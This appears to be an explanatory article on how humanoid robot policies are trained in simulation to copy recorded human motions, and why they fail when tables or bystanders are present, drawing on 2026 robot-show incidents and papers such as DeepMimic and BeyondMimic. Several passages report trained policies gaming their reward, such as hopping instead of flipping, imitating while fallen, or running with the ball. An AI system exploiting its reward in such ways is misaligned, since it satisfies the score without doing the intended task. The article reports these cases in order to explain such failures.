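# Why robot policies trained in simulation repeat a recorded motion and fail when the surroundings change

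## Robot policies, simulators and recorded motions

When a humanoid robot in a research laboratory dances, kicks or vaults, a policy usually controls its joints. A policy is a trained function, almost always a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into its next action. To make one, engineers commonly record a person performing the movement, fit the recording to the robot's body, and reward a simulated robot for copying it until the copy is good enough to try on the real machine. This method has made humanoids agile within a few years, but an agile robot may still fail when a table, a person or a box is somewhere new. Two incidents in 2026 drew public attention to this problem.

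One incident took place in Cupertino, California, where a humanoid in an apron reading "I'm good" was entertaining diners at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao. The local television station KTVU reports in *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* that, in a two-minute video, the robot swings its arms and kicks its legs, comes too close to the diners, and slaps a table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. Three employees were needed to restrain the robot, and its legs kept marching while they held it. Jacobs writes in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one of them was also using her phone, apparently to find the controls in the robot's companion app. Staff eventually switched the robot off, and it froze in mid-move. Nobody was hurt. The video spread in March, and Ngo (2026) wrote on 18 March in *Dancing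 humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* that the incident had happened a few weeks before.

Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". According to eWeek's account of that statement, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, the company said that the whole routine was preprogrammed, that the robot stood closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that "the limited space affected its movement during the performance". Employees said a worker had started the high-energy dance by accident, according to ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), which relays the Mercury News. Both accounts can be true. A vigorous routine started by mistake in a spot with no room for it would look much like the video, though a software fault might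 too.

The other incident, in Urumqi in north-west China, did more harm. On 1 June, Children's Day, a humanoid was giving a martial arts show at the amusement park in the city's botanical garden. The closest to a first-hand report is Sing Tao Headline (2026), *宇树科技︱機械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片*, which describes the video and relays what the boy's parent told the newspaper Dahe Daily. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, punched and kicked its way across a carpet, turned suddenly, and side-kicked a boy of about six who could not get out of the way in time. He doubled over in pain, and the robot immediately stopped and stepped back. The parent said that the boy was all right and that the staff had not reacted at all. When Dahe Daily telephoned the park, someone hung up. According to Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026), in *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光*, the park's own manager was operating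 the robot, and no cordon kept the children away from it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the robot in *Incident 1536* as "likely" a G1 and the exact cause of the kick as not established.

Neither the control software nor the cause is public in either case. "Preprogrammed" could describe a learned policy that follows a recorded dance, or an older kind of controller that plays back a fixed list of joint angles. People were also involved in both events, using a remote control or an app. In a worse accident in November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl, who lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. China Newsweek's review of several such accidents, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, 2026),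 points to casual operator training and the lack of a common safety standard for robot shows. In Hong Kong, a legislator asked whether the government would require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026). The Cupertino and Urumqi events raise the question of whether a trained policy would continue its movement in a space that no longer has room for it, but without such records they are not evidence either way. Answering that question requires knowing what such a policy receives, what it outputs, and what its training rewards.

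### Observation, action and reward

A policy runs in a loop, typically about 50 times a second. At each step it receives an observation, which is a list of numbers, and returns an action, which is another list. The version of the G1 that many laboratories use has 29 motorised joints, so the action is usually 29 numbers, one per joint. A neural network computes the action from the observation, and training changes only the network's weights.

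The numbers in the observation can come from two kinds of sensing. Proprioception is the robot's sensing of its own body. Encoders measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial sensor measures how the body tilts and turns. Exteroception is its sensing of the world outside, by camera, depth sensor or laser scanner. A robot can carry sensors that its policy doesn't use. The G1 has a depth camera and a laser scanner in its head, but if the designers of a dance policy include only joint angles, joint speeds and tilt in its inputs, nothing the camera detects can affect the dance. A table then changes the observation only after a hand hits it, and only indirectly, by making the arm lag behind its intended position.

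The reward is a number that a formula, written by the designers, assigns to each step. For a walking robot it might rise as the robot's speed approaches the commanded speed and fall with wasted energy. For a copied dance it measures how close the robot is to the recorded pose. Reinforcement learning is the process of adjusting the weights so that the expected total of these numbers grows. In symbols, training maximises

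J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many trials, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. That is far enough ahead for a policy to learn to place a foot now so as not to topple a moment later. Nothing in the sum concerns tables or bystanders unless somebody writes a term for them, or unless bumping into them in training costs reward in some other way.

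The policy learns by trial and error, without examples of the right actions. It begins with random weights, and the simulated robot collapses almost at once. The training program adds small random variations to the actions, works out which variations earned more reward than the policy had been averaging in similar situations, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. It repeats this process thousands of times with the updated policy. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much a single update can change the policy, so that one lucky batch of trials does not undo earlier learning. A trial normally ends when the robot falls, and the robot loses any reward it would have earned in the rest of the trial. Staying balanced therefore increases the total reward even if the reward formula has no term for balance.

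### From a target angle to a torque

Motors produce torque, that is, turning force. Most humanoid policies do not choose torques directly. Each of the 29 numbers is a target angle, and a simple joint controller, which runs several hundred times a second or faster, converts it:

torque = kp(target − angle) − kd × speed

Here kp is the stiffness and kd is the damping. The joint behaves like a spring with a shock absorber, pulling harder the further it is from its target and braking harder the faster it moves. For example, an elbow might have a kp of 40 newton-metres per radian and a kd of 1 newton-metre-second per radian, which are illustrative but realistic values. If the target is 1.0 radian, the current angle is 0.7 radians and the speed is 2 radians per second, the torque is 40 × 0.3 − 1 × 2 = 10 newton-metres.

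The targets are better understood as a way of commanding forces than as a picture of the pose the robot is about to take. Each joint is driven as if by a spring that exerts no force at the target angle, so a joint that carries weight settles some way off its target. A knee that needs 30 newton-metres to hold the body up, with a kp of 150, comes to rest 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short. In training, the policy learns to set targets beyond the angles it needs.

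The same formula applies when a table edge blocks the forearm. The joint's speed drops to zero, so the damping term vanishes, and the gap between the target and the actual angle widens as the dance continues. At a gap of half a radian, the elbow in the example exerts a torque of 20 newton-metres. At a hand 25 centimetres from the joint, this is a force of 80 newtons, roughly the weight of 8 kilograms. The controller keeps pushing, up to the motor's limit, until the target changes, and only the policy can change it. The formula has no term for the obstacle, so the controller pushes as hard against a person's arm as against a table. Engineers can lower kp to make contact gentler, but the joint then follows fast movements, such as kicks and dances, less closely.

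### Why the training happens in a simulator

A physics simulator uses the torques, the masses of the robot's parts and the points where the robot touches the ground to calculate the resulting accelerations. It then moves everything forward by a few milliseconds and repeats the calculation. A single graphics processor can do this for thousands of robots in parallel, all running the same policy and contributing to the same update. With 4,096 copies, a common number, one hour of simulated time yields about 170 days of experience.

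The other reason to train in simulation is that a policy starting from random weights falls over continually. A real humanoid would strip its gears or hurt somebody long before it learned to stand, whereas a simulator can instantly reset its robot to any pose, including the middle of a kick. The simulator also has exact values for quantities that a real robot can only estimate, such as the height of its pelvis or the force under each foot, and the reward formula can use them.

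Simulated physics is only approximate. Real friction varies, real motors respond late, and a policy can come to depend on details that exist only in the simulation. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics during training. A simulator also contains only what someone has put into it, and a simulation for learning a dance needs only a robot and a flat floor. Researchers call the range of situations that a policy meets in training, together with how often it meets each one, its training distribution. If no training scene had a table within arm's reach, a restaurant lies outside that distribution, and the difference between the restaurant and the training scenes is an environment shift.

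### Fitting a human movement to a robot's body

The movement usually starts with a person. A motion-capture studio tracks markers on a performer's body, or software estimates the poses from ordinary video. The result is a sequence of skeleton poses, with tens of poses per second. The robot cannot use these directly because its body differs from a human's. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, its limbs are proportioned differently from a dancer's, and it has nothing like a human spine. Some of its joints also have a smaller range of motion than a human's.

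Retargeting is the step that translates the human poses into robot poses. The software first pairs up points on the two bodies, such as hands, elbows, feet and pelvis, and scales the human positions to the robot's size. For each frame it then searches for the joint angles q that make the following sum as small as possible, while keeping every joint inside its limits:

Σ wᵢ ‖pᵢ(q) − xᵢ‖²

In this expression, xᵢ is the scaled position of the human's point i, pᵢ(q) is the position of the robot's matching point at joint angles q, and wᵢ is the weight given to that point. Many methods also match the orientation of the limbs. The output often needs repair because feet slide or sink into the floor, arms pass through the chest, or joint angles jump from one frame to the next.

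The reference motion is the sequence of poses that the robot will train to reproduce. It is a table of the joint angles and the position and tilt of the pelvis for each frame. The table contains no forces, so it can include a leap that the robot's motors are too weak to perform. Reinforcement learning is therefore needed to find actions that bring a body with weight and limited strength close to those poses. The table usually leaves out the room as well. If the dancer moved around an object in the studio, the robot receives the dancer's poses but no information about the object.

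### What "the robot failed" can mean

A robot can fail by falling, by staying upright but missing the task, or by hitting something or someone. It misses the task when, for example, its dance drifts away from the recording or its foot misses the box it should land on. Researchers measure falls by the share of trials in which the robot stays upright, and task performance by the distance from the reference poses or by whether the robot reached its goal. Collisions need separate measurements, such as the number of unintended contacts, their force, or the smallest distance to a person.

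A robot can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. As far as the Cupertino video shows, the robot kept its balance and went on with its dance, so someone judging only its balance and steps would have found little fault. In that narrow sense, Haidilao's statement that it was "not malfunctioning" may well be correct. The robot in Urumqi also stayed on its feet after the kick. In Chengdu in February 2026, according to China Newsweek, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show and knocked down an elderly spectator, so it both missed its task and hit a person. A robot can also miss its task without hitting anyone, for example by breaking off its dance when a child walks up to it, as most people would want it to do.

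Papers on copying recorded motions mostly report how often the robot falls and how far it strays from the recording. These measures are close to what the reward already tracks, and they are easy to collect in a simulator with an empty floor. The robot has nothing to hit there, so a near-perfect score doesn't show whether it would avoid obstacles.

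## How a policy learns to copy one recorded motion

The standard way of teaching a robot a recorded motion comes from computer animation. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to do backflips, cartwheels and spinning kicks by rewarding them at every step for resembling a motion-capture clip. Robotics labs adopted the method, and much current work on the Unitree G1 uses the version from *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025). The method produces a tracking policy, which is trained with a reward that depends on how close the robot stays to a reference motion.

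Training repeats the usual cycle of running trials and updating the policy. Each trial starts with the simulated robot in a pose from the clip. The program scores each step by how closely the robot matches the clip's pose for that moment, and it stops the trial when the clip ends or the robot strays too far from the recorded motion.

### Cleaning the clip

A policy can only copy a clip that the robot's body could at least roughly perform, so researchers filter and correct the clips before training. In *KungfuBot*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) taught a G1 kicks, punches and Tai Chi from ordinary video. Software first estimates the performer's pose in each frame. A filter then measures the distance on the floor between the point directly below the body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure, where the floor's support effectively acts. If the two are far apart for too many frames in a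 row, the filter discards the clip, because a robot could hardly keep its balance. In a test on 10 clips, it rejected four. The researchers trained a policy on each of these anyway, and even the best one got through only 54 per cent of its clip on average. For clips that pass, the program finds the frames in which an ankle is low and hardly moving, treats that foot as planted, and shifts the whole body up or down until its lowest point touches the floor.

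Retargeting adds errors of its own. *PHUMA* (2025), a collection of 73 hours of retargeted motion, reports that one common tool introduces errors by scaling performers by their height. A short performer's poses make the robot crouch when it should stand, while a tall performer's poses lock its knees and lift its feet off the floor. *PHUMA*'s own method first fits the limb lengths to the robot and keeps the feet on the ground. Policies trained on its output scored 89.9 on the test motions, compared with 84.0 for policies trained on the other tool's output. *PHUMA* also leaves out movements such as sitting, which need more than a floor, so the remaining motions suit a robot on flat, empty ground.

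### A score for resemblance

DeepMimic's imitation reward adds up four terms at each step:

r = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

The pose term compares the orientation of every joint with the reference, and the velocity term compares how fast the joints turn. The other two terms compare the positions of the hands and feet and of the centre of mass. Each term has the form exp(−k × e), where e is the sum of the squared errors. The term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows, and it falls faster when k is larger. For the hands and feet k is 40, so one hand 10 centimetres out of place reduces that term to exp(−40 × 0.01), or 0.67. For the centre of mass k is 10, and the same 10-centimetre error reduces the term to 0.90.

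The exponential keeps the reward within fixed bounds, which Xie and colleagues say helps to stabilise training. It also means that the strictness of each term must be chosen carefully. A term that is too lenient stays near 1 whatever the robot does, while one that is too strict stays near 0, so a small improvement barely raises the reward. KungfuBot therefore starts leniently and tightens each term as the average error falls. During training on one punch, the tolerated error for the head and hands shrank from about 3.2 centimetres to about 1.8.

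The policy also needs to know how far through the clip it should be. A performer may stand with lowered arms both before a kick and after it, and the right next action differs. DeepMimic supplies this information as a single number, the phase:

φ = t / T

Here t is the time since the clip began and T is the clip's length, so the phase φ runs from 0 to 1 and restarts for a cyclic motion such as walking. For the humanoid character, the phase is one of 197 input numbers, and the others describe the positions, rotations and speeds of the body's parts. The spinning kick lasts 1.28 seconds and the policy acts 30 times a second, so the phase grows by about 0.026 per step, even if the body falls behind. If something held the leg for half a second, the phase would advance by almost 0.4 before the leg came free, and the policy would then be choosing actions for a much later part of the kick. Peng and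 colleagues list this as a limitation because it gives the policy little freedom to adjust its timing. KungfuBot gives the same kind of phase to a real robot.

### Random starts and early endings

A backflip is hard to learn from its beginning. Until the character can land, jumping earns less reward than standing still, because a failed jump ends in a fall. The character also has to complete a full rotation by chance before it can learn that rotating brings reward. Peng and colleagues solved this by starting each trial at a random point in the clip, with the body's pose and speed matching the recording at that point. They call this reference state initialisation. Some trials then begin upside down in mid-air and others just before touchdown, so the policy can learn to land before it learns to jump.

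A trial also ends as soon as the torso or head touches the ground, a rule called early termination. This penalizes falls and keeps the training data useful, since an untrained policy would otherwise spend most of its simulated time on the ground.

Peng and colleagues measured each technique's contribution by training policies without it. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible reward. Each test began from a fixed pose and continued even after a fall.

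| Motion | Both techniques | Early termination only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Neither technique makes much difference for walking. For the other three motions, removing early termination cuts the score by more than half. Some characters trained without it fell over and then imitated the motion while lying on the ground. That makes sense, since joint orientations account for 65 per cent of the reward and a body on its back can still match many of them.

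Removing the random starts barely changes the scores, but it can change the behaviour completely. The backflip policy trained without them never flips, but makes a small backward hop, stays upright and still scores 0.730. A policy can therefore get a respectable tracking score without performing the essential part of the motion. Most of the figures come from a single training run per policy, so the 0.01 difference for the spinning kick is not meaningful, but the gaps of 0.4 and more are too large to dismiss for that reason.

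The finished policies can recover from pushes, so they do more than play back a list of poses. Peng and colleagues pushed the characters at the pelvis for a fifth of a second, harder each time, until they fell. The policy for the spinning kick withstood a forward push of 690 newtons and a sideways push of 600, although training had included no pushes. The researchers suspect that the random variations in the actions during training taught the policy to recover. The policy reacts to the push's effect on its own body and recovers by returning to the motion in the clip.

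### What BeyondMimic's policy receives

BeyondMimic applies the same cycle to a real G1. Its tracking stage, which precedes a separate stage for planning movements, uses one set of training settings for every motion. The policy receives a single snapshot at each step. For a robot with 29 joints, the full observation contains 160 numbers:

| Input | Count |
|---|---|
| Angles and speeds of the joints in the reference motion | 58 |
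| Position error of the anchor body | 3 |
| Orientation error of the anchor body | 6 |
| Linear and angular velocity of the robot's base | 6 |
| Actual joint angles and joint speeds | 58 |
| The policy's previous action | 29 |

The anchor body is one part of the robot, usually the torso or pelvis, used to represent the robot's overall position and heading. The anchor errors measure how far that part is from where the clip puts it. The reference angles and speeds replace DeepMimic's phase number, because the pose due at each moment indicates how far the clip has run. Liao and colleagues say that these values serve "solely as phase information", since the policy does not have to reproduce each angle exactly. The values give the policy more detail about the current moment than a phase number does, but the clip still runs at a fixed rate.

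Later systems use similar lists. *QTOP* (2026) drops the position error and the linear velocity, which a real robot can only estimate, and uses 154 numbers for the same 29 joints. In *RobotDancing* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the policy receives the next reference angles and outputs corrections to them. If the correction is zero, the joint controller aims at the recorded pose.

Every number in the table describes either the reference or the robot itself. For movements such as getting up from the floor, where the usual estimate of the robot's position becomes unreliable, Liao and colleagues sometimes use the laser scanner to correct that estimate. The policy still receives no description of the robot's surroundings from the scan.

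Training also uses a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. The program uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic receives privileged information, meaning exact data from the simulator that the real robot cannot observe. Here, that data is the pose of every body part relative to the anchor. The robot does not need the critic after training.

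### What the reward counts

BeyondMimic's main reward has four terms, for the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. Each has the form

exp(−error / σ²)

where the error is the squared deviation averaged over those parts, and σ is the deviation that the designers regard as normal. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, a later system with the same first author, print the values for their version of this reward: 0.3 metres for position, 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) for orientation, 1 metre per second for linear velocity and 3.14 radians per second for angular velocity. Each term is worth at most 1. Two more terms, worth at most 0.5 each, compare the position and orientation of the robot's root with the clip. A perfect step therefore earns 5.

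BeyondMimic subtracts three penalties from the tracking reward. The first applies when a joint nears the end of its range, and the second when consecutive actions differ sharply. The third, which is the only penalty for contact, counts the body parts other than the hands and feet that press against another part of the robot with more than a set force.

During ordinary training, random variations in the actions make the limbs jitter. According to *SuperMimic*, when the clip brings two body parts close together, the policy can press them against each other to damp the jitter and raise its velocity score. The contact penalty discourages this. *SuperMimic* trains its policy without the random variations, so it removes the penalty, leaving no contact term in the reward.

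Other designs word their contact rules more broadly. Sun and colleagues heavily penalize collisions with the environment as well as with the robot's own body. This penalty can affect the policy only if the simulator contains something to hit, and their policy, too, receives only proprioception and reference angles. *MoViC* (2026), whose reward tracks 12 body parts, lists the feet and forearms as the parts that may make contact. The list does not specify what they may touch, so a forearm on a table edge would be allowed.

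An illustration shows how these numbers treat a movement around an obstacle. Lu and Chen (2026), in *∇Mimic*, use the same reward with 14 tracked body parts. Suppose that the robot moves one hand 0.3 metres away from its reference position to miss a table, and that the other 13 parts are exactly where they should be. The averaged squared error is 0.3² / 14, or about 0.0064. Dividing by σ², which is 0.09, gives 1/14, and the position term becomes

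exp(−1/14) ≈ 0.93

The detour lowers the reward by 0.07 out of a possible 5. If the hand's speed also differs from the reference by 1 metre per second, the velocity term drops by another 0.07. The elbow would probably have to move as well, but the total loss would remain small. If all 14 parts were 0.3 metres off, the position term would fall to 0.37.

Some tracking rewards are stricter. In DeepMimic, the same hand would reduce the hands-and-feet term almost to zero and lower the total reward by about 15 per cent of its maximum. With the final tolerance that KungfuBot reached for its punch, the term for the head and hands would also fall almost to zero. Engineers who tighten the tolerance to get a more exact copy also increase the reward that the policy loses when it departs from the recorded motion.

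In an empty simulator, a policy that moves its hand aside loses 0.07 in reward at every step and gains nothing, so training removes the detour even though the penalty is small. Adding a table alone would not reliably change this, because a hand that the table stops 0.3 metres short of its target has the same position error, and so the same position score, as a hand that steers around the table. Deducting 0.2 for each step of contact would make the detour worthwhile in this example, provided that the policy received information about where the table was.

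DeepMimic includes an experiment in which the policy received both a task reward and the input it needed. Peng and colleagues placed a ball at a random spot 0.6 to 0.8 metres from the character, gave the policy its position, and made hitting it with the spinning kick worth 30 per cent of the reward and imitation worth the other 70 per cent. This policy hit the ball in 99 per cent of 100 trials, while a policy trained only to imitate the kick hit it in 19 per cent. For a baseball pitch aimed at a target, the success rates were 75 per cent with both rewards and 5 per cent with imitation alone. Training can therefore produce a motion that adapts to an object. The two goals can also conflict. A policy trained only to hit the pitching target succeeded in 93 per cent of trials, but it did so by running towards the target with the ball.

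### Practising the hard seconds

BeyondMimic ends a trial when the anchor's height or tilt differs too much from the reference, or when a hand or foot is at the wrong height. SuperMimic keeps the anchor rules and drops the one for hands and feet. Its limits are a height difference of 0.25 metres and a tilt difference of about 78 degrees for an upright pose. These rules allow a crouch, a jump or a handstand when the clip contains one, whereas DeepMimic's rule against the torso touching the ground would forbid a roll. The rules are part of the training program, not the policy, so on the real robot nothing ends the motion when a hand is stuck at the wrong height unless engineers add a separate monitor.

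Random starts also need refinement when a clip lasts minutes. In a three-minute dance with one cartwheel, very few trials would begin near the cartwheel, and most of the practice would go to steps that the policy has already learned. BeyondMimic divides the clip into one-second segments and records how often trials that start in each segment fail. The chance of starting in segment s is then

p(s) = λ/S + (1 − λ) × F(s)

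S is the number of segments. F(s) is the segment's share of the failures, and it also partly counts failures in the seconds that follow, because a fall usually results from a mistake made shortly before. The fraction λ keeps some practice on every segment so that the policy does not forget the easy ones. For example, if λ were 0.1 and every failure came from the cartwheel, about 90 per cent of the trials would start at the cartwheel or just before it.

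Liao and colleagues trained policies with and without this sampling and counted the iterations (rounds of collecting trials and updating the weights) until each policy could complete the whole motion in a different simulator. With the sampling, a short clip of a footballer's goal celebration took 1,500 iterations instead of 3,000. The effect was greater on long clips. Policies for two dances and a fighting sequence succeeded after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations with the sampling, but without it they still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance after 30,000. Failure here means that the robot stops following the motion, so the extra practice goes to the parts that are hard for its body. A segment in which the arms swing wide enough to hit a bystander gets no extra practice if the robot performs it without trouble.

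In the second simulator, the policies completed all 25 long clips that Liao and colleagues selected at random from LAFAN1, a public motion-capture collection. The researchers then tested the policies on the real G1. Because the test field was small, they ran 29 difficult excerpts, including two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. The robot also performed a side kick five times in a row without losing stability or accuracy. It occasionally failed because of errors in estimating its own position and movement, particularly while getting up from the floor.

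Training has become much faster since DeepMimic, which often needed several days to learn one skill. Lu and Chen trained a single policy on all 40 LAFAN1 clips with one graphics processor, and it reached 82 per cent of the maximum reward in 20 minutes. They optimise BeyondMimic's tracking terms, so their policy reaches the same objective sooner. SuperMimic reports training only on flat ground, with work on terrain and objects still under way.

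### Drifting across the floor

A real robot never lands exactly where the performer did. Its feet slip, someone pushes it, and after a minute of dancing it may be half a metre from the planned spot. If the reward insisted on the original positions, the robot would lose most of its score while dancing perfectly well. BeyondMimic avoids this by moving the reference along with the robot. Seen from above, the target for each body part is

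target = a + R (x − a_ref)

where a is the actual position of the robot's anchor, a_ref is the anchor's position in the clip, x is the body part's position in the clip, and R turns everything by the difference in heading. Heights come from the clip unchanged.

Suppose the robot has slid 0.4 metres to the left. Without this correction, all 14 body parts would be 0.4 metres from their targets, and the position term would drop to exp(−0.16/0.09), or 0.17. With it, the targets move by the same amount and the term stays at 1. The root terms in SuperMimic's reward have the opposite effect because they compare the robot with the original path. Here the root's position term would fall from 0.5 to about 0.1, so returning to the path would earn more reward. To return, the policy needs an estimate of the robot's position. Policies such as those in *QTOP* and ∇Mimic do not receive one, so they cannot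 measure how far the robot has moved across the floor.

Tolerating drift does not teach a policy to avoid objects. To avoid a person, the robot has to move in a direction that depends on where the person is, but re-anchoring removes the penalty for displacement equally in every direction. Sliding half a metre towards a row of spectators earns the same body-tracking score as sliding half a metre away from them. The targets for the hands and feet move with the torso, so after a slide towards the spectators, a kick that cleared the front row by 60 centimetres in rehearsal would clear it by 10. A policy that does correct its drift heads back to the path in the clip, even if a child has stepped onto that path.

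## Why the trained policy does not respond to its surroundings

A tracking policy can ignore a table or a child for three reasons. The designers may have left the object out of the policy's inputs. They may have included it but kept it in the same place throughout training. Or another input, such as the phase, may already predict the right action so well that information about the object adds almost nothing. These failures look the same to an observer, but the first calls for a sensor and the other two call for different training.

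### When the obstacle is not an input

Most tracking policies, including BeyondMimic's, receive nothing about the room. Let s be the state of the robot's body, c the current frame of the reference motion and e the position of a table. The policy computes its action from s and c alone:

a = π(s, c)

If this policy starts from the same pose in two rooms that differ only in e, its first observation is the same in both, and so is its first action. As long as the robot doesn't touch the table in either room, its body then moves the same way in both, so the observations and actions also match at every later step. Sensor noise makes any two runs differ slightly, but those differences don't depend on the table. A memory of earlier steps, a larger network or longer training would not help, because the history of observations would still be the same in both rooms.

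If engineers placed tables around the simulator, a policy that cannot detect them would learn the behavior with the highest average reward. Suppose a dance calls for one step to the side, and a table stands on the left in half the rooms and on the right in the other half. A clear step earns a reward of 1, a step into the table earns 0, and standing still earns 0.6. A policy that receives the table's position can earn 1 in every room. A policy that doesn't receive it averages 0.5 whichever way it steps, so it does best by standing still.

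*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) distinguishes cases where such a compromise works from cases where it cannot. If the best actions in different settings are similar, as when the robot's mass or the friction changes a little, one policy can do nearly as well as possible in all of them without knowing which setting it is in. If the same action has opposite effects in two settings, as when a motor is reversed in one of them, no single policy can do well in both without that knowledge. Changes in friction are usually of the first kind, while moving a table from one side to the other is of the second. Randomising friction can therefore make a blind robot more robust, but randomising the furniture would mostly make it overcautious.

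### Whether this is overfitting

It is tempting to say that a dance policy that hits a table has "overfitted" to its clip. The word has an exact meaning, which depends on how well the policy does outside training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each training situation θ as a random draw from a wider distribution. If R(π, θ) is the total reward that policy π earns in situation θ, and training uses n situations, then

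J_train(π) = (1/n) Σ R(π, θᵢ)

J(π) = E[R(π, θ)]

generalisation gap = J_train(π) − J(π)

where E is the average over the whole distribution. In the usual textbook sense, a policy π overfits if another available policy π′ does no better in training but better over the whole distribution:

J_train(π′) ≤ J_train(π) and J(π′) > J(π)

In the example of the sideways step, suppose every training room has its table on the left. The blind policy learns to step right and averages 1 in training but 0.5 over all rooms, a gap of 0.5. It has overfitted, because standing still would earn 0.6 in every room, which is less in training but more overall. If training includes both kinds of room equally, the policy learns to stand still and earns 0.6 in old and new rooms. It no longer overfits, since the gap is zero, but a policy that received the table's position would earn 1.

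The total shortfall therefore has two parts:

J(best sighted) − J(π) = [J(best sighted) − J(best blind)] + [J(best blind) − J(π)]

The left bracket is the loss caused by the missing input. It is 0.4 in the example, and no amount of training data reduces it. Overfitting contributes only to the right bracket, which is 0.1 for the policy that always steps to the right.

"Overfitting" is also the wrong word for a policy trained on an empty floor because the definition of the gap assumes that the training situations come from the distribution in which the robot will work. If that distribution consists of empty floors, the policy may be optimal and its gap zero. A failure in a restaurant then comes from the environment shift, since the training task had nothing to hit. Calling the result overfitting suggests collecting more data of the same kind, but practice on more empty floors would not help.

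### When the obstacle never moves

If the policy also receives the table's position, so that a = π(s, c, e), but the table stays at the same place e₀ in every trial, training evaluates the policy only at e₀. Any two policies that choose the same actions there get the same training reward, whatever they would do if the table moved. One might steer around the table, another might ignore it, and a third might swing towards it. The training reward doesn't favour the one that steers around it. If training produces either of the others, the policy has overfitted in the exact sense, because a better policy was available with the same training reward.

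A simple linear policy, a = w·s + v·e, shows what can happen to the unused input. Here a is the action, s is the robot's state, and e describes the surroundings, which have the same value e₀ throughout training. Each training update changes the weight v in proportion to e₀. If e is a height map, a grid of ground and obstacle heights around the robot, then e₀ = 0 on a flat, empty floor. The update to v is then always zero, so v keeps its random initial value. When a table appears, the policy responds to it arbitrarily.

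Song and colleagues solve a related case exactly. The policy observes two scrambled copies of a state s, which consists of n numbers. The first copy is scrambled the same way in every level (their term for a training situation). The second, which has p numbers, is scrambled in a new way in each level. The best action cancels the state (a = −s), and the loss is half the squared length of whatever remains. In a single level, the policy can take a share α of its answer from the first copy and 1 − α from the second. Every such mixture has zero training loss, but only α = 1 works in the next level. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes them only in directions that occur in the training data, so any part of the random initial weights outside those directions stays in the policy however long it trains.

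With n = 10 and p = 1,000, their formula gives a cost of 5 for a policy that does nothing. A policy that starts from zero weights reaches zero cost in training, but its expected cost in new levels is 1.26 after training on one level and 0.05 after ten. Starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.75 to the expected cost after one level and 0.50 after ten. Training on more levels quickly reduces the error from reading the wrong copy, but it reduces the error left by the initial weights much more slowly.

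Training seems to favour simpler policies among those that perform equally well. Song and colleagues found that adding layers to a linear policy narrowed the gap between training and test scores, even though the extra layers did not let the policy compute anything new. This bias helps in their experiments, because the changing part of the observation is a distraction that the policy should ignore. But a robot's policy should use the table, and the simplest treatment of an input that never varied in training is to ignore it, so the same bias would probably make the robot more likely to overlook the table. The bias is also a weak safeguard against distractions. On 100 training levels of CoinRun, a platform game, most of the networks they tried reached the full score of 10, but these networks scored only between 3 and 6.5 in the test.

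### When another input gives the answer away

A policy can also ignore an obstacle that varies in training if something easier to read varies with it. Song and colleagues trained a policy on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the character earns reward by moving to the right, and mapped which parts of the picture influenced its actions. The timer and the background objects had a strong influence, because both change as the character advances. A policy that received only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are modest but larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

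In a tracking policy, the phase or the reference pose can play the part of the scoreboard. Suppose that engineers record ten clips of a person vaulting a box, with the box at a different distance each time, and rebuild each box in the simulator. The policy receives the box's position, which now varies. But each clip always comes with its own box, so the reference poses already determine when to jump. In the notation of information theory,

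I(a; e | c) = 0

The quantity I measures how much the box's position e helps predict the right action a once the reference c is known. If someone moves the box but plays the same reference clip, a policy that relies on the reference jumps at the box's old position.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the condition that a sound policy should meet. Let u be the feature that ought to determine the action and v the convenient substitute. Then

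P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

so a change in v alone should leave the action as it was. Policies tend to break this condition when v is correlated with u in training and easier to learn. A reference pose is a short list of exact numbers, whereas a network has to pick the box out of thousands of depth readings, so the reference is much the easier of the two.

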